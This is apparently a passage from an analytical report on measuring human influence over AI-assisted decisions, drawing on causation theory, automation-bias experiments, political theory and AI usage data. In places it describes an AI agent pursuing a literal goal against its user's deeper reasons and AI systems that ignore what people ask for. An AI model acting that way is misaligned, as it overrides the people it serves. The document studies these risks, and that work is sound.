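The working definition of influence suggests instead comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened if she had judged the claim differently. Her own judgement went against the AI's on 1,200 claims (or would have, had she formed one), and the outcome followed her judgement on 200 of them, or one in six. If the same rate applied to the other 8,800, a change in her view of a claim would have had a one in six chance of changing the outcome. The true figure could be higher, because the 8,800 may be easier claims on which she would notice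 a bad recommendation. The estimate depends on knowing what she would have decided alone, which ordinary office records don't show.

### What caused a particular outcome?

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a well-known example where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet her throw clearly caused it to break.

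The causes of particular events are called *actual causes*. In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of them that handles such cases. The analyst writes equations for how each variable depends on the others and applies the but-for test under altered circumstances. The original definition allows the analyst to suppose, within certain limits, that other variables had different values, whereas Halpern's 2015 modification only allows holding them at their actual values.

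The 8,800 claims resemble another of Halpern's examples, in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest. Under the original definition, both are causes, because the fire would depend on the lightning if nobody had dropped the match, and on the match if there had been no lightning. Under the modified definition, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. Under the original definition, then, the reviewer is a cause of 9,000 of the benefit outcomes and the AI is a cause of 9,800. These figures add up to 188% of the outcomes because an outcome can have several causes, so we can't read them as shares.

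The answer changes if one party acted first. If the reviewer sees a recommendation and accepts it without forming a judgement, the AI is in Suzy's position. The reviewer's own judgement would have produced the same result, but she never made one, so only the AI's recommendation is a cause. If she instead makes up her mind before she looks at the recommendation, her judgement is the cause. We could therefore use software logs that show the order of events to tell these cases apart, which we can't do from the totals.

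The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern shows that adding a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning" to the model of the fire makes the lightning the only cause, and the match is no longer even part of a cause. A variable for "the lightning started the fire without a match" would have the opposite effect. An analyst could therefore make either the AI or the reviewer the sole cause of all 8,800 outcomes by adding one variable. Halpern considers this an advantage, because the variables reflect what the analyst cares about. That is reasonable for a court with a specific question, but it is a weakness in a measure that officials or suppliers may want to manipulate.

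Halpern admits he knows of no way to argue convincingly that one definition is right. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but his own analysis produced twelve distinct formal definitions.

### Splitting the difference

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. A party's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

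1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. A party that is not a cause has a degree of zero. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

On each of the 8,800 overdetermined claims, one change, removing the other party, is enough to make either party decisive, so the reviewer and the AI each have a degree of 1/2. The reviewer has a degree of 1 on the 200 claims where she overrode the AI, and the AI has a degree of 1 on the 1,000 claims where it changed her decision. Averaged over all 10,000 claims, her degree is (200 + 4,400)/10,000 = 46% and the AI's is 54%.

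These averages add up to 100% only by coincidence, so they aren't shares. The degrees of the eleven voters, for example, add up to 11/6. If the AI always acted first, it would again be in Suzy's position and the reviewer would be in Billy's. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy zero, so the AI's average would still be 54%, but the reviewer's would be only 2%.

The *Shapley value*, the calculation behind the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power, always adds up. It is the amount by which a party changes the result on joining, averaged over every possible order. Let v be 1 if a given set of parties would have produced the actual outcome and 0 if not. The reviewer's value is then

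½[v(reviewer) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(both) − v(AI)]

For an overdetermined claim, the Shapley value is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. The averages are again 46% and 54%, but the two methods disagree in other cases. In the 11–0 election, each voter's Shapley value is 1/11, while their degree of responsibility is 1/6. If approval required both the reviewer and the AI to agree, each would have a Shapley value of 1/2 for an approved claim but a degree of responsibility of 1.

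The Shapley value also depends on what would happen if nobody did anything. If the council automatically paid every claim that no one had examined, the reviewer and the AI would both get zero for claims that each would have approved.

Both methods' results also depend on the number of parties. Suppose the council buys a second AI system that always agrees with the first. Three parties now share the 8,800 claims, so the reviewer's average falls from 46% to 31%, although she makes the same decisions for the same reasons.

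Some objections to these methods concern blame more than influence. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that under the Shapley value, whoever contributes more to a task may get more of the blame when it goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have given what they know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

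Some evidence suggests that the rule matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the rule was better than the simple counterfactual test at predicting how people assigned responsibility within groups. But people's intuitions about who deserves credit may be a poor guide to how much an outcome depended on each person.

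### What the recommendation leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give people no credit for agreeing with a machine. They ask how uncertain the outcome still is once an analyst knows what the machine did:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, Y is the AI's recommendation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result is 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome and 1 if it is no help in predicting the outcome.

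Suppose the AI recommends refusing half of the claims, and the reviewer overrides 2% of its recommendations to refuse and 2% of its recommendations to approve. The uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit if we don't know the recommendation and 0.14 bits if we do, so the reviewer's responsibility is 14%. The other 86% includes decisions that she would have made anyway, so it is not the AI's share. The 1,000 claims on which the AI changed her mind don't affect the result.

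The formula can also produce strange results. A reviewer who reversed every recommendation would score zero, because the recommendations would still predict the outcomes perfectly. A reviewer who ignored the recommendations and tossed a coin would score 100%. The measure is more useful when people are trying to decide well, as in Douer and Meyer's own application.

Douer and Meyer model a weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, with an operator who makes the final decision. The operator is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the system is. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility is below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, responsibility is close to zero. The operator's responsibility is the same whether they have to approve each attack or can only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude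 that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since someone with full authority who uses it as well as possible may contribute very little.

The exception is when the operator and the system's designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse. A rational operator then relies less on the system, and the operator's responsibility can rise to between 40% and 50%, even with a system three times as good. So people contribute most when their aims differ from those built into the system.

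| Method | Reviewer | AI | Treatment of the 8,800 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one party | 2% | 10% | Neither gets credit |
| Actual causation, original definition | 90% | 98% | Both get full credit |
| Degree of responsibility | 46% | 54% | Half each |
| Shapley value | 46% | 54% | Half each |
| Douer and Meyer | 14% | Not defined | No credit to the reviewer for agreeing |

The council could defend almost any claim about its reviewer by choosing which row of this table to cite. It would do better to publish the three counts (200, 1,000 and 8,800), because they don't depend on a theory of how to divide them.

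### When a person only sets the goal

Often nobody reviews an AI agent's individual decisions. Suppose a librarian tells an agent to cut the building's energy bill by 20%, and it turns down the heating and closes the reading room on Sundays. Her goal and the agent were both necessary for these changes, so she and the agent each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. Douer and Meyer's formula gives the librarian zero, because the agent's chosen action determines the outcome. None of these numbers measures whether the agent did what she wanted.

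Research on *meaningful human control* addresses this more directly. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give it two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it is able to do, and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

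They illustrate tracking with software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. Its answers were good, but it was only detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system that gets the right results for the wrong reasons fails the tracking condition. Similarly, a good match between policy and opinion doesn't prove that opinion influenced policy.

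Tracking is close to the working definition of influence, since both depend on what the system would have done if people's reasons had been different. Under this condition, the librarian can also be in control without approving each step. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons are relevant. A system can satisfy the condition by responding to the reasons of its designers or legislators instead of its user's, so an analyst still has to choose whose influence to measure.

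Tracing requires at least one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use, whereas people can influence an outcome without doing either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody does both, so there is a gap in responsibility even though everyone means well. Meeting the tracking and tracing conditions doesn't guarantee good results, because a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both.

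Later researchers have tried to make tracking measurable by dividing people's reasons into levels. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, lists moral reasons such as obeying the rules, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. Other researchers have used these levels to develop a quantitative formulation for vehicle control.

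The levels matter because a system may follow some and not others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. The library's agent might save exactly 20% by closing the reading room, even though the librarian wanted the savings to keep it open. She could test which of her reasons the agent follows by running it many times with different instructions. If a new savings target changed the plan in 98 of 100 runs, but an explanation of why she needed the money changed it in only 30, her target would influence the plan much more than her reason for setting it.

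Control is harder to measure when people and machines act at the same time. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with partly automated steering. In each automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene. The researchers compared how the drivers behaved with how they rated the experience. As predicted, drivers felt less understood by the car when they had to fight it for the steering wheel. But contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failures felt that they had *more* control. The sample was small and consisted of students and researchers, so George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary. The findings are still a reason not to measure control only by asking people whether they feel it.

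### What an override rate can show

RAND suggests watching override rate, time to decide and scope of authority. All three signs are fairly easy to record, but each can mislead.

An override rate depends on how good the AI is as well as how carefully the reviewer checks it. If an AI makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations and a careful reviewer catches them all, the rate is 2%. If another AI makes 2,000 mistakes in as many recommendations and a careless reviewer catches one in ten, the rate is also 2%. Research on deference can have the same problem. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias (relying too much on automated advice) by how often participants agreed with the AI, but people may also agree with an AI because its advice is good.

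The design of the software also affects how often people correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. The benefits office could therefore lower its override rate just by requiring the reviewer to fill in a form each time she disagreed.

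The scope of the AI's authority is useful mainly as a check on the other figures. If the council let the AI decide another 30,000 claims without review, the override rate on reviewed claims would stay at 2%, but the override rate across all claims would fall to 0.5%. Wide authority doesn't prove that people have lost influence, though, since an AI with many tasks might follow their goals faithfully in all of them.

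### Experiments with wrong advice

An override rate is much more informative when a researcher knows which recommendations were wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an optional AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

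In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot overrode it 7.3% of the time when it was right and 20.2% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still accepted about four in five wrong answers. A comparison group with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is evidence of deference, because some people must have accepted wrong answers to puzzles they would have solved alone.

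These figures also show that an override rate means little by itself. If the same people used a chatbot that was right 98% of the time, and overrode right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would override 7.6% of its answers. About 95% of those overrides would be mistakes.

Shaw and Nave's other experiments tested what makes people more careful. A 30-second limit hardly changed how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). But on puzzles they had to solve without the chatbot, it cut their success rate from 46.9% to 32.6%. So time to decide may indicate whether people can form their own judgement, but having more time doesn't mean that they will use it. When people were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, they overrode wrong answers more often (42.3%, up from 20.0%) and followed correct ones slightly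 more often.

Wrong advice from AI can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for a randomly chosen group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. The trial took place in Pakistan in mid-2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

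An earlier experiment found even larger effects with advice that only appeared to come from AI. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and that the suggested category was wrong for 12 of the last 40. The least experienced group rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

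*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up to the physicians' trial. The 72 doctors in the follow-up saw advice from a newer ChatGPT model, with errors in three of the six cases. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each piece of advice, and they scored significantly higher than the rest. Their higher scores don't show that they relied more on their own judgement, because the ratings came from three other AI models and the doctors may simply have deferred to those.

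Other research suggests that deference is weaker in ordinary professional work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none. The council therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewer accepts four in five wrong recommendations, and would have to test her on claims like those she normally handles.

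In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public classified aircraft as friendly or hostile in ten scenarios. They answered once before receiving advice and again afterwards, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct. The first answer shows what the person would have decided alone, which ordinary records don't include.

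The council could do the same with a random sample of claims, as long as someone corrected any planted errors before they affected a claimant. The sample would let it estimate how many of the year's outcomes were overrides, how many the AI had changed and how many were overdetermined. The planted errors would show how firmly the reviewer held to her view when the AI contradicted it. But people who have written down an answer may be more reluctant to abandon it, so the test could overstate her usual independence. In the interview with RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux describes using this effect on purpose. He sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

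### From single decisions to a society

Many outcomes depend on several decisions, and people's total influence on those outcomes depends on how the decisions combine. Averaging reviewers' influence across offices would therefore not measure people's influence over society, even if every office measured its own reviewers accurately.

Suppose 20 landlords use AI systems to screen tenants, and all the systems recommend refusing a particular applicant. Each landlord independently has a 5% chance of overriding the recommendation. The applicant needs only one landlord to accept her, so the chance that an override gets her a home is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Suppose also that a café needs permits from five officials, whose AI systems all recommend refusal. Each official independently has a 50% chance of overriding the recommendation, but the café needs all five permits, so its chance is 0.5⁵, or 3%.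 Each official has ten times as much influence over a single decision as each landlord, yet the officials together are far less likely to change the outcome. If the landlords tended to override the same recommendations, the applicant's chance would fall from 64% to as little as 5%, even though each landlord would still have a 5% chance of overriding.

People can also influence many outcomes without taking part in any individual decision. If voters persuaded the council to make housing benefit more generous, and the AI and the reviewer both applied the new rule, thousands of outcomes might change with no increase in overrides. The reviewer's share would measure her influence over how the office applied the rule, but not the voters' influence over the rule itself.

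People's share of a recorded decision can also overstate their influence when an AI system controls the agenda. If the system draws up three plans for a town and the council chooses freely among them, the council's share of the recorded decision is 100%, even if residents wanted a fourth plan that the system left out.

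## Can influence be separated from how well people fare?

A plan that residents had no part in choosing may still serve them well. AI could improve people's lives while reducing their influence, by running hospitals, farms and budgets better than people did but taking less notice of what anyone asked for.

All four combinations of high and low influence with high and low welfare already exist.

| | High welfare | Low welfare |
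|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Norway: high incomes, long lives and governments that voters can replace | Malawi: one of the world's poorest countries, but voters removed sitting presidents in 2020 and 2025 |
| **Low influence** | Qatar: citizens are among the richest people in the world, and an emir appoints the government | North Korea: chronic food shortages and no competitive elections |

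These placements are rough. Removing a president shows that Malawians influence who governs them, but a government with little money has few options to offer them. The entry for Qatar covers only its citizens, but most people who live there are foreign workers.

### Luck and decisiveness

The political theorist Brian Barry defined two terms for this distinction, which Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck*. A person's *luck* is how likely they are to get their way if they do nothing, and their *decisiveness* is how much an effort on their part would add to that chance. On these definitions, if Mexico's interests coincided with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's did, that would make Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

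Under a benevolent ruler, subjects might get what they want 95% of the time, whether or not they petition him. Their luck, meaning their chance of getting what they want without trying, is 0.95. Their decisiveness, meaning how much trying raises that chance, is 0. In a contested democracy, a group of citizens might get what it wants 50% of the time if it stays at home and 60% if it campaigns, so its luck is 0.50 and its decisiveness is 0.10. The citizens can improve their chances by trying, which the ruler's subjects cannot do even though they are much more likely to get what they want.

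Barry's terms don't specify why the ruler does what his subjects want. He may happen to share their tastes, or he may find out what they want and act on it. Suppose the question is whether to build a bridge, and the citizens of the democracy could campaign as effectively against it as for it.

| | Decisiveness | Chance of a bridge if people want it | Chance if they oppose it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
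| Ruler who shares his subjects' tastes | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ruler who follows his subjects' wishes | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Contested democracy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last column shows influence under the working definition, which measures what people's wants change, whereas decisiveness measures what their efforts change. The two can therefore give completely different results for the ruler who follows his subjects' wishes.

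The same test helps with a dispute about business. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's ideas, calls some groups "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists, whose interests politicians protect for electoral reasons. Lukes and Haglund reply that a match between policy and capitalists' interests that lasts for decades is hardly luck, and that investors constrain politicians by going about their normal business. We can ask whether policy would follow investors if they wanted something else. If it would, they have influence, even if they never lobby anyone.

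### Why influence might matter in itself

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar distinction in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, between how a person's own life goes, which is their well-being, and their agency. Agency covers everything they value and try to bring about, including things that leave them worse off in some way. Someone close enough to save a drowning man has more agency than someone too far away to help, though the rescuer may end up cold and wet.

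Sen also separated control from what he called effective power. An unconscious patient has no control over his treatment, but he still has effective power if the doctors choose a treatment because he would have chosen it, even though another would be better for his health. He also has influence under the working definition, since the treatment would have been different if he had held different values.

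Philip Pettit thinks this isn't enough. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time, even if he never does. Pettit calls this *domination*. Testing for it requires a different counterfactual, in which people's wants stay the same but the will of whoever has power over them changes. Suppose a town's budget system follows residents' wishes, but its supplier could change that without asking anyone. The residents have influence under the working definition, but the supplier still dominates them. An index could record both influence and domination. Domination may even be easier to establish, because contracts and software permissions show who can change the system.

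In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim to as much opportunity as anyone else for informed, autonomous influence over political decisions, because unequal influence can make some people the inferiors of others. He rejects the idea that they have a claim to get the policies they prefer. His argument is a good reason to record how influence is distributed, and not just how often policy matches opinion. It is a weaker reason to worry about everyone losing influence, since if nobody has any, everyone's influence is equal. The argument applies clearly if a few owners control the AI systems that govern everyone else, but less clearly if nobody controls them.

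### The case for counting only outcomes

Other philosophers think political influence matters only as a means to good outcomes. Richard Arneson defends this view of democracy, arguing that the best political system is whichever produces the best results over time. On this view, if a benevolent ruler or an AI system reliably did better than voters, people would lose nothing important by giving up the vote.

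*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) makes a more modest argument about voting rules. It defines *success* as getting the result you voted for, whether or not your vote was crucial, and argues that success matters more to voters than decisiveness does. People often confuse the two because of a mathematical coincidence. If every pattern of votes is equally likely, then

success = (1 + decisiveness)/2

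If every pattern of votes is equally likely, each member of a five-person committee that decides by majority is decisive with probability 0.375. Their probability of success is half of that plus one half, or 0.6875. The paper proves that this formula holds for all voting rules only under that condition. If the five members always agree, each of them is always successful and never decisive. Success is therefore a particularly bad guide to a person's influence where people mostly agree.

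An index based only on outcomes would record things like life expectancy, income and safety, and would include influence only where it affects them. Residents' say over their drinking water would count for far more than their say over the colour of the benches. This would settle how much weight to give each decision, a problem that makes other measures of influence hard to construct. But the index wouldn't show a loss of influence until people were already worse off.

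That delay should worry even people who value influence only as a means. Suppose the benevolent ruler has a 5% chance each year of giving way to a successor who grants people's wishes only 20% of the time and whom nobody can remove. People start with a 95% chance of getting what they want, but after 13 years their expected chance is below the 60% that citizens have in the contested democracy. Anyone measuring influence would have seen from the start that people could not remove a bad successor.

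### What people will pay to decide

Economists have tried to find out whether people value making decisions themselves, regardless of the results. This is difficult because people who choose not to delegate a decision may expect to choose better than someone else would.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) developed a way around this problem in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In each of ten games, a participant could keep the right to run a risky project or delegate it to a partner. The participant stated the minimum effort she would require from the partner in order to delegate. At that level of effort, keeping the right and delegating it should be equally attractive to her. Each option also amounts to a lottery with known payoffs, so the researchers later asked her to value the two lotteries without mentioning who had made the decisions.

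On average, the 69 participants valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the lotteries they had accepted in order to stay in charge. If they had cared only about the payoffs, they would have valued the two equally. About 83% of them placed a positive value on deciding. This value roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the stakes. It was also higher when the partner's interests were closer to the participant's own, which is surprising if people mainly enjoy having power over others.

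In an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), participants could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own beliefs about who would get it right, they would have maximised their earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to sacrifice between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Owens and colleagues called this a "control premium".

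However, not everyone wants to decide. *Choosing (not) to choose*, published by Freundt, Herz and Kopp in June 2026, describes an online study of 1,422 people. The researchers found two lotteries that a participant liked equally, then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between them rather than let another person choose. Choosing could bring almost no material benefit, but people were willing to pay an average of 5% of the expected value. Of the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose and 27.1% would pay *not* to.

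When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average payment fell by half. So part of what people dislike may be having another person decide for them. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) similarly found that participants were more willing to delegate to an AI agent than to a human, although they delegated too little even when they knew that the agent performed better than they did. If this is also true outside the laboratory, people may let software make decisions that they would not have let other people make.

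*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which the most popular form of AI help did not produce the largest gains. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. They could use an AI adviser in one game, a coach that commented on their own proposals in another, and a delegate that traded for them in a third. The same AI model powered all three. Although 44% of participants liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate, only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. With the adviser and the coach, people often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, and their own proposals created less value.

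This is good evidence that control can be separated from material gain, at least in one stylised game. It is weaker evidence about influence, because the delegate traded on each participant's behalf. All these experiments also separate deciding only from money, not from welfare in general. Someone who enjoys choosing is better off for having a choice, and Sen himself counts freedom of choice as part of the quality of life.

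### Does democracy make people richer and healthier?

If influence and welfare usually moved together, one could be a useful guide to the other even if they are distinct. The best evidence on whether they do comes from countries that became or stopped being democracies, although holding elections is only a rough indicator of influence.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth*, the best-known study, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% in the long run. The estimate accounts for lasting differences between countries and for the path of each country's GDP before it changed its system. According to MIT News, Acemoglu attributes the increase partly to broad investment in health and skills.

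Later work has made the size of the effect less certain. In a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Eberhardt showed that the result was sensitive to dropping a small number of observations. When he allowed the effect to differ between countries, the long-run gain was about half as large. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) reanalysed 148 countries from the original data and found an immediate effect similar to the original estimate. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests that some early gains overlap with changes in countries' international alignments, while a separate link with democracy emerges more slowly.

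Two studies disagree more fundamentally. Economic crises often bring down dictatorships, and growth might have recovered afterwards under any government. An Inter-American Development Bank paper, summarised by The Living Library, used a survey of 165 experts to exclude transitions caused by economic turmoil. It found no effect of democracy on growth in the remaining cases. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) finds that democracy has reduced growth since 2000, and that life satisfaction has also grown more slowly in democracies. Narita suggests that populism and protectionism have weakened trade and investment.

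The evidence on health is also mixed. *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kudamatsu, 2012) compared children born to the same mother before and after a country became democratic. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 12% of the average rate. Bollyky and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Lancet* that adult life expectancy, leaving out deaths from HIV, was about 3% higher ten years after a transition to democracy. But *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (Ross, 2006) argued that many earlier comparisons had left out dictatorships with good health records. When Ross corrected for this, democracy had little or no effect on child mortality.

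Democracy probably brings modest benefits on average, but they vary widely between countries and periods. Average income in Qatar is more than fifty times that in Malawi, so even a 20% gain in income would be tiny by comparison. We can therefore infer very little about how much influence people have from how rich their country is.

### Hard cases

People who gladly delegate don't necessarily lose influence. A resident whose AI proxy faithfully represents her keeps her influence, and she avoids domination if she can also dismiss the proxy. But if 90% of a town's residents voted to let an AI system set the budget for 20 years, with no right to reverse the decision and no duty on the system to follow their wishes, the vote would be a use of influence that left all residents with none over the budget. People who moved to the town later would never have had any. An index should show this loss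 even if everyone is delighted with the budgets.

People can also use influence badly. Suppose residents vote to stop treating their drinking water, and hundreds of them fall ill. If they understood the risk and preferred lower taxes, an index should record high influence and low welfare. If it lowered their influence score because they chose badly, it would be measuring whether its authors approved of the choice. If someone had wrongly told the residents that the water was safe without treatment, they would still have influenced whether the treatment plant stayed open, but their wish for safe water would not have influenced the water they got. An analyst would then have to report influence over the policy separately from influence over its results.

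Poverty can itself reduce people's influence. A council that hears objections on a weekday afternoon will hear few from people who would lose a day's pay by attending. Lukes and Haglund give the example of American employers, who can prolong a dispute until their workers run out of money. But raising a whole country's income doesn't reliably give its people more influence. *Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (2025) estimates that income has a positive but very small effect on democracy. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) suggests that average effects look so small because the effect is negative in poorer countries and positive in richer ones.

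### What belongs in an index

Mixing welfare into an influence score can hide the change that the score is supposed to detect. Suppose an index averages responsiveness with life satisfaction, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If responsiveness falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after AI systems take over most public services, while life satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the index stays at 0.55.

Some welfare variables still help explain why influence has changed, because people need certain things before they can affect a decision. A variable is useful for this if it measures people's means to change outcomes, rather than only how good the outcomes were.

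| Variable | Relation to influence | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Free time, literacy, access to transport and legal help | People need them to follow decisions and contest them | In a model of the causes of influence |
| Hunger or illness severe enough to stop people taking part | Removes the means of influence | In the same model, but only in this narrow form |
| Average income | Can be both a cause and a result of influence | Outside the score, as a control variable |
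| Life expectancy and life satisfaction | Mostly show how well people fare | In a separate report on welfare |
| Satisfaction with the government's decisions | Can be high when people have no influence over them | Outside the score |

Even the causes of influence should stay out of the score when researchers can measure influence directly. When they can't, they may have to estimate influence from its causes, and should then check regularly that those causes still have the same effect. AI could change that effect. For example, a household that earns $30,000 a year in wages can threaten to withhold its work. If AI replaces its jobs and the government pays it $30,000 a year instead, the household can buy the same things but no longer has work to withhold.

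## What do current data on AI use reveal about human influence?

AI companies publish much of the data on how people use AI. These data describe in detail what AI systems do, but to assess human influence we also need to know what people wanted and whether the results depended on what they wanted. In January 2026, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* made this objection to adoption figures, which don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them.

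Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at two software firms. At the first, customers ask for features, engineers describe them and AI agents build them. At the second, an AI system also chooses the features, ignoring customers' requests, and the engineers approve its list without reading it. The firms have the same adoption figure, but customers influence the product only at the first. Data on AI use are evidence about influence only if they differ between these two firms.

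### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index classifies how people use Claude. Its latest report, from June 2026, counts a conversation as *automation* if the user hands over a task with little or no further input ("translate this document") or only comments on the result. Other conversations count as *augmentation*, such as when someone develops a draft with Claude or uses it to learn. The report compares users by their share of automated conversations but gives no overall split between the two categories.

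A high automation share doesn't imply low human influence. Translation, for example, is usually automated but leaves Claude little to decide, because someone who has a letter translated has already decided what it says and who will receive it. Anthropic has therefore measured autonomy separately since January 2026, defining it as "the degree to which users delegate decision-making to Claude" (quoted in Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026*, 2026).

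Claude rates the autonomy in each conversation on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations and calculations score lowest, while apps, games and presentations score high. Scores average 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in ordinary conversations. About two-thirds of this difference arises because people delegate more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, producing a blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in an ordinary conversation but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

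The drop from 13 rounds to one may not be a loss of influence, because the user may have spent most of the 13 rounds correcting misunderstandings, or may have put everything that mattered into the single prompt. The autonomy score reflects how much a request leaves open, so two bakers who each ask for a website could have the same score even if one gets the design she would have chosen and the other gets a template that Claude gives everyone.

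The index doesn't measure how the output would have changed if the user had wanted something else. Anthropic could estimate this by rerunning a sample of requests with one aim changed. For example, if a baker asking for a website wanted orders from restaurants instead of passers-by, the parts she left to Claude should change too. The index would also need to record what users do with the output, because a blog post that the user throws away influences no one.

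Anthropic has also linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to records of how they use Claude. Those who automated more were more likely to expect AI to improve their work over the next year in all six respects the survey covered, including pay, job security and autonomy. This supports the objection to adoption figures, since the people who delegate most don't seem to feel that they are losing out. But it is weak evidence that they aren't losing out, because the survey excluded infrequent users, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, and people who already like AI may delegate more.

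A gain for these users would also not necessarily be a gain for workers as a whole. More than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. If employers need fewer junior staff, those workers lose the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues consider so important, and a survey of people who regularly use Claude could easily miss them.

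### How much involvement workers want

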